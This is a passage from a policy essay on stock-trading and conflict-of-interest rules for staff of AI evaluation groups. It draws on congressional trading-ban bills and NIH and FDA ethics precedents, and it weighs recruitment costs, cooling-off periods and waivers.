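| Senator Josh Hawley's bill | Banned | Banned, including for the president and vice president | Passed a Senate committee in 2025; no floor vote |

All four also cover spouses and dependent children, and the Stop Insider Trading Act exempts widely held funds. Only 13 Democrats voted for the bill in July, partly because Republicans had added an unrelated requirement for voters to show photo ID. On September 30, a motion to take it up in the Senate won 53 votes to 47, seven short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

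Representative Bryan Steil then reintroduced the bill. House leaders pulled a vote on December 1 because some Republicans thought the bill didn't go far enough, and the House cleared the way for debate the next day (Griffiths, 2026, *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

Roll Call reported that the stricter House bill had bipartisan support but stalled when Democratic leaders insisted that it also cover the president and vice president. Tim Burchett, a Republican who helped write it, voted for the weaker bill in July to keep the effort alive. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight took the opposite view in *Senate Strikes Down Watered-Down Stock Trading Ban* (2026), arguing that the Senate's rejection of a weak bill showed the need for real reform.

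A ban on purchases does not reduce bias from shares that a member of Congress already owns. Suppose she owns $500,000 of a lab's shares and is voting on a licensing bill that would cut their value by 10%. She would lose $50,000 if the bill passed, with or without the Stop Insider Trading Act. The stricter bills would remove her financial incentive to vote against it.

The Act is also a questionable remedy for insider trading, because it bans buying but allows selling. The SEC staff's advantage came entirely from sales, and the congressional leaders in Wei and Zhou's study tended to sell before regulators acted against a company. A member who hears bad news about a company in a private briefing could still sell a week later.

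The public notice would help because other investors could sell before the member did and push the price down. But under the bill, officials must withdraw the notice if she decides not to sell, according to IssueVoter's *Require public notice before members of Congress can sell stocks?*. Unless another provision limits repeated notices, she could file one every week and sell only when a briefing gave her a reason to. Investors would soon learn to ignore her notices. The Fed's rule against cancelling trades would prevent this.

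The ban applies to securities issued by publicly traded companies and to comparable economic interests. It might therefore allow a member to buy a stake in a private lab. That stake could be harder to sell than public stock and could give her a longer-lasting reason to protect the lab.

### Trading rules for evaluators

A group such as METR or Apollo could combine the better parts of these rules in a page or so:

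1. **Restricted list.** Staff, their spouses and their dependants may not buy shares in any company on a published list of labs and closely linked companies.
2. **Pre-clearance.** They must ask a compliance officer before trading any other individual stock, and once they have approval they must trade on the agreed date.
3. **No short positions or event bets.** They may not bet against a listed company, or stake money on model releases, test results, AI laws or anything else their work might let them predict.
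4. **Blackout until publication.** They may not sell listed shares that they already own from the day they gain access to a lab until its report has been public for at least two trading days.

The list of restricted companies should stay the same whichever lab is under review. If the compliance officer added a company whenever an assessment began, everyone on staff would learn from the addition that something was happening there. Refusals can also leak information. If an evaluator's requests to buy shares in a small software company are usually approved, they might draw conclusions from a sudden refusal. Banning trades in all individual stocks would avoid these leaks, and staff could still buy diversified funds.

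The rules should cover everyone who can see the schedule of assessments, including administrators who don't work with the models. METR's limits on who knows about unreleased models help, but in an organisation of about 35 people, someone can learn a lot from changes in colleagues' routines, such as absences from lunch.

A trading blackout may need to continue after an evaluation is published. After METR published its redacted November assessment, its staff still knew things that investors didn't. The blackout should last until the lab has disclosed the important information or that information has gone out of date. Embedded evaluators move from one confidential project to the next, so they could be barred from trading in listed companies for as long as they do the job.

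A long blackout would prevent recruits who arrive with lab shares from selling them. They could instead sell through a preset trading plan of the kind Anthropic has considered for its employees. SEC rules require people who aren't directors or officers to wait at least 30 days between adopting such a plan and making the first trade. Recruits would have to adopt the plan before they saw anything confidential, and they would stay off assessments of that lab until they had sold all their shares.

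Brokers can send an employer copies of every trade made in the accounts of an employee and her spouse. Polymarket accounts are harder to monitor because users trade through digital wallets that don't carry their names. An evaluation group could require staff to declare their wallets, but a dishonest employee would leave one out. Prosecutors say they traced the account "AlphaRaccoon" to Spagnuolo, so users can sometimes be identified, but a small nonprofit can't investigate the way the FBI can.

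The penalty should not depend on proof that an employee used inside information. An evaluation group could make the employee give up any profit, tell the lab, and have a colleague without access to the profitable information recheck her work. It could dismiss her for a deliberate trade, as OpenAI did with its employee. A husband's forgotten purchase of ten shares should lead to a warning and a prompt report, because staff who expect to lose their jobs over an honest mistake have a reason to hide it.

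## Do strict rules drive away people with expertise?

Trading rules barely affect an evaluator who owns only index funds, but a ban on holding lab shares is a much greater burden for one who has spent years at a lab and has most of her wealth in its stock. Critics of bans fear that she will stay at the lab, and that evaluation groups will be left with people who are independent but know less about frontier models. Two American health agencies heard similar warnings when their conflict rules became stricter in the 2000s.

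### The National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency, loosened its ethics rules in 1995, partly to recruit and keep scientists. From 2003, news stories accused hundreds of NIH scientists of dubious practices, including consulting for or owning stock in companies that might benefit from the agency's support. NIH director Elias Zerhouni told a congressional committee that the 1995 change had led to the consulting practices that embarrassed the agency, according to Relias Media's *NIH’s new ethics rules create controversy*.

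On February 1, 2005, Zerhouni banned NIH scientists from consulting for drug, biotechnology and medical device companies (Bloom, 2005, *NIH consulting ban a matter of ethics*). The ban also covered research institutes that NIH funds. Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules* reported that employees in key positions and their immediate families would also have to sell their stock in biomedical firms.

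Recruiters began getting calls within a week of the new NIH ethics rules, according to *Stricter Bans on Certain Extracurricular Activities Could Have Impact on Industry* (Dutton, 2005). A group representing several thousand NIH scientists proposed looser limits on consulting and stock, arguing that the new rules would "severely and irreparably compromise" the agency's mission (Agres, *Alternative NIH ethics rules*).

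The final rules, announced that August, kept the consulting ban, as SSTI's *Ban on Outside Consulting with Industry Remains in Force* reported. But they required only about 200 senior staff to sell shares, and even they could keep up to $15,000 of stock in each company. What happened next is therefore better evidence about the effects of banning outside work than of banning share ownership.

NIH then surveyed its staff, and about 8,000 replied. According to NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results*, 56% thought the rules would hurt recruitment and 55% thought they would hurt retention. But only 14% expected the rules to hurt their own careers, while 67% expected no effect and 19% expected a benefit. Many employees evidently thought the rules would drive away other people. Scientists were considerably more pessimistic than other staff, as were people who had already had to act on the rules.

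Personnel records for 2005 showed no change in the rate at which NIH scientists resigned or retired. These records are better evidence of actual departures than the survey, but they are early and could have missed a modest effect. If 50 of 1,000 scientists normally leave each year, chance alone could easily produce 40 departures one year and 60 the next. The records also exclude people who never applied.

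Zerhouni decided not to revise the rules. In California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*, an NIH official promised the agency would be the first to argue for changes if objective evidence showed harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, an NIH bioethicist who had helped write the alternative rules, thought the survey should already serve as a warning. In The Scientist's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*, he said an absolute ban on consulting went "way beyond" preventing conflicts.

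Researchers later surveyed 900 NIH scientists and research administrators, between October 2008 and January 2009, and 70% replied. The rules had cut the share who consulted for industry from 33% to 8%. Of those who replied, 80% called the rules too restrictive and 77% thought they hindered NIH's mission. But the scientists were publishing as much as before, about 5.3 articles a year each. The survey didn't include anyone who had quit over the rules, so it shows that those who stayed remained productive but can't show whether anyone important left.

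### Limits on waivers for FDA advisers

Congress tightened the rules for the FDA's outside advisers in 2007 after bad publicity (Williams, *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*, 2009). Advisers could no longer take part in a meeting if its outcome might affect their finances or those of their immediate family. The FDA could grant a waiver if the panel needed an adviser's "essential expertise", but the law capped the number of waivers each year. For fiscal year 2012, the cap was 11.5% of members (Policy & Medicine, *FDA User Fee Acts*, 2012).

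Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reported that as many as 24% of FDA committee seats were vacant at some point that year. Some people feared the vacancies would slow drug approvals, and in 2012 Congress removed the caps on waivers. Pink Sheet predicted that this might not change the FDA's practices much but could make seats easier to fill. That would make sense if the FDA wasn't using all its allowed waivers but the caps still discouraged some experts from applying.

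Senior FDA officials blamed strict conflict rules for their difficulty in recruiting committee members. RPM Report's *Conflict Over Conflicts* described recruitment as a persistent problem, especially after 2007, though the FDA had reduced its vacancies by the time Congress was considering looser rules. But the agency's recruiting methods may have made its committees hard to fill under any rules. Before the 2007 law, the FDA found candidates through official notices, brochures at meetings and word of mouth, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

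Vacancies also don't show how much expertise the panels lost. Drug companies presumably hire specialists they respect, so the most conflicted doctors may be among the best informed, or they may just be well connected. It is hard to find good evidence on whether excluded advisers knew more than their replacements. The voting studies suggest that panels would usually have reached the same decision without their conflicted members, but a vote count can't show whether one of those members spotted a problem the others had missed.

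The argument for exceptions is stronger in narrow fields. The FDA issued six waivers for a three-day meeting on whether to withdraw certain uses of three cancer drugs after disappointing trials. The doctors who understand such drugs best have often helped to test them. AI has similarly narrow specialties, and perhaps only a few people outside the labs know how a particular kind of training run goes wrong.

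### What a lab employee gives up

METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" without giving figures. But METR is a nonprofit and has no stock to offer, so a recruit from a lab can take a large pay cut even if her salary stays the same.

The table below estimates the cost to an engineer who leaves halfway through a four-year stock grant. It assumes that:

- the lab pays her $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in stock a year, and would have renewed the grant on the same terms;
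- METR would match her salary, while a government institute would pay $200,000;
- she has kept all $1.2 million of her vested shares;
- the lab is still private, its share price stays the same, and she can sell her shares now only at a 30% discount.

| Loss over four years | Moving to METR | Moving to a government institute | Would she avoid it if she could keep her shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0 | $800,000 | No |
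| Unvested stock she forfeits | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | No |
| Later grants she never receives | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | No |
| Discount on her vested shares | $360,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| **Total** | **$2,760,000** | **$3,560,000** | |

On these assumptions, the ban accounts for 13% of what she loses by moving to METR. She would lose the rest by leaving the lab, even if METR let her keep all her shares.

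The discount disappears if the lab is listed and she is free to sell. She may still feel she is giving up future growth. If she expects the lab's shares to return 15% a year and a broad fund to return 7%, she will think that selling $1.2 million of shares costs her about $530,000 over four years. She will also pay some tax earlier. But the shares could just as easily do worse than the fund, as happened within days to people who bought Anthropic's shares at the first public trade.

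The ban matters much more to early employees with large holdings in a private lab. Selling $8 million of shares at once at a 30% discount would cost $2.4 million, as much as the engineer's lost stock pay over four years, and selling $20 million would cost $6 million. People this wealthy can absorb the loss most easily, but they also have enough money to retire instead.

A ban that covers spouses creates a different problem if the engineer's husband works at the same lab. He can't sell stock that hasn't vested, so he would have to give it up or she would have to turn down the job. An evaluation group that wanted to hire her could have her evaluate only unrelated labs, though she would still have a stake in how her husband's employer compared with them.

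### Moves between labs and evaluators

Some researchers have left AI labs for METR despite the pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced he would join METR. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, and METR listed him among its technical staff in November. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both had raised concerns about increasingly capable AI.

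In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he thought the public could not see what was happening at the frontier and that he wanted to show independent checks were possible. He did not mention his shares or a cooling-off period. It is not publicly known whether either man still owns stock in his former employer, or whether METR has kept them away from assessments of those companies.

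The two moves show that METR can attract people from frontier labs, but not that a ban would be harmless, since nobody knows whether either man had to sell anything. Both cases are also unusual, because people who resign out of fear for humanity probably care less about money than the colleagues who stay. Anthropic announced in October, after Benton had made his decision, that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity.

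More safety researchers may be moving to the labs than leaving them. During an online debate about where safety researchers work, one commenter listed nine who had joined Anthropic after working full-time on safety in universities or nonprofits. He expected a couple of mistakes in his lists and mentioned some former METR staff as less clear cases. This is one person's count from memory, but it suggests that evaluators should worry at least as much about losing staff to the labs as about failing to recruit from them.

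### What cooling-off periods would cost

If an evaluation group hires someone from a lab, a cooling-off period would keep her off assessments of that lab for, say, a year. The group would lose her help on the lab she knows best, and some of her knowledge would be out of date by the time she could use it, because labs change their models and training methods quickly. During the year, she could still train colleagues or design tests for public models from companies that don't compete with her old employer.

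A cooling-off period for people leaving for a lab might put off more applicants. Take an evaluator who earns $400,000 and could earn $1 million at a lab. A year's delay would cost her $600,000. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will want such a job, the rule has an expected cost to her of

$600,000 × 0.20 = $120,000

on the day she applies to METR. If she never wants to work at a lab, it costs her nothing. The rule therefore discourages precisely the people with the conflict, though some of them may also be the best engineers.

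OpenAI's protocols for assessors include cool-off periods, but an evaluation group may find it hard to impose one in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking another job. A law on AI audits could avoid this problem by penalizing the old employer, as the SEC does with audit firms. It could disqualify an evaluation group for a year if the lead author of its last report on a lab joined that lab. The group would then have a good reason to choose lead authors who planned to stay.

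### Ways to keep the experts

Giving new hires **time to sell** their shares is the cheapest remedy. The engineer in the table saves $360,000 if she can wait for a public listing and the price holds. Until she sells, she must not work on anything involving her old lab or its competitors. The rule needs a deadline for selling, because a lab that keeps postponing its listing could otherwise leave her able to do only part of her job for years.

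**Higher pay.** Closing the $600,000 annual pay gap for 25 technical staff would cost $15 million a year. Compensating only for the ban, at $360,000 for each of five recruits a year, would cost $1.8 million a year. A fund supported by several frontier labs could afford even the larger sum, but a group that lives on donations would struggle to. Extra pay would not persuade people who expect their lab stock to increase tenfold.

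Experts with a financial conflict could advise evaluators without taking part in their decisions. A researcher with lab shares could explain how a training system works, answer written questions, and leave before the evaluators discuss their conclusions. Evaluation groups should not pay her, because a fee would also give her a financial interest in being invited back. She could still mislead the evaluators by leaving something out. They could ask a second expert with no shares in the lab the same questions, and publish any important disagreement between the two.

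Narrow, public waivers could let experts with financial conflicts work on AI assessments. In 2008 the FDA posted online, month by month, the waivers it had granted to voting members (*Waivers for Conflicts of Interest for Voting Members*, 2008). An AI waiver could cover one person and one assessment. It should give the value of the person's holding, explain why nobody else could do the work, and list the decisions the person will stay out of. A percentage cap on waivers like the FDA's would work badly for small assessment teams. For METR's six people at Anthropic, 11.5% is less than one person, so the cap would rule out waivers entirely. A limit of one waiver per team would be simpler, and the person who has it should never be the lead author.

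The lab under review should not decide who gets a waiver. OpenAI can screen Transluce staff for conflicts, which is sensible if someone owns shares in Anthropic, but a lab could use a strict conflict rule as an excuse to reject its toughest critic. A public body could decide instead, or an association of evaluators if no public body exists.

### Data that would settle the question

NIH planned to survey its current staff, people who had recently left and people who might apply. AI evaluation groups could survey the same three groups, but should trust records more than stated intentions. Every year, the FDA has to report how many vacancies each advisory committee has, how many people were nominated and how many nominees were willing to serve. Evaluation groups could publish similar figures, including how many candidates withdrew after learning about the rules on shares.

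An experiment would be more convincing. Several evaluation groups that were undecided about a ban could invite the same pool of engineers to apply for jobs. They would state in a random half of the invitations that staff must sell their lab shares within a year, and in the other half that staff must disclose them. The groups would have to hold each recruit to the rule in their invitation. To detect a fall in the application rate from 10% to 6%, they would need to invite about 720 people in each half.

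They should also compare how good the applicants were. METR already gives candidates take-home work tests and short work trials. Staff could mark these without knowing which invitation each candidate had received. Fewer applications would matter little if the best ten candidates scored as well under the ban as under disclosure. A sharp fall in the top scores would be much better evidence against bans than a survey in which employees predict that their colleagues will quit.
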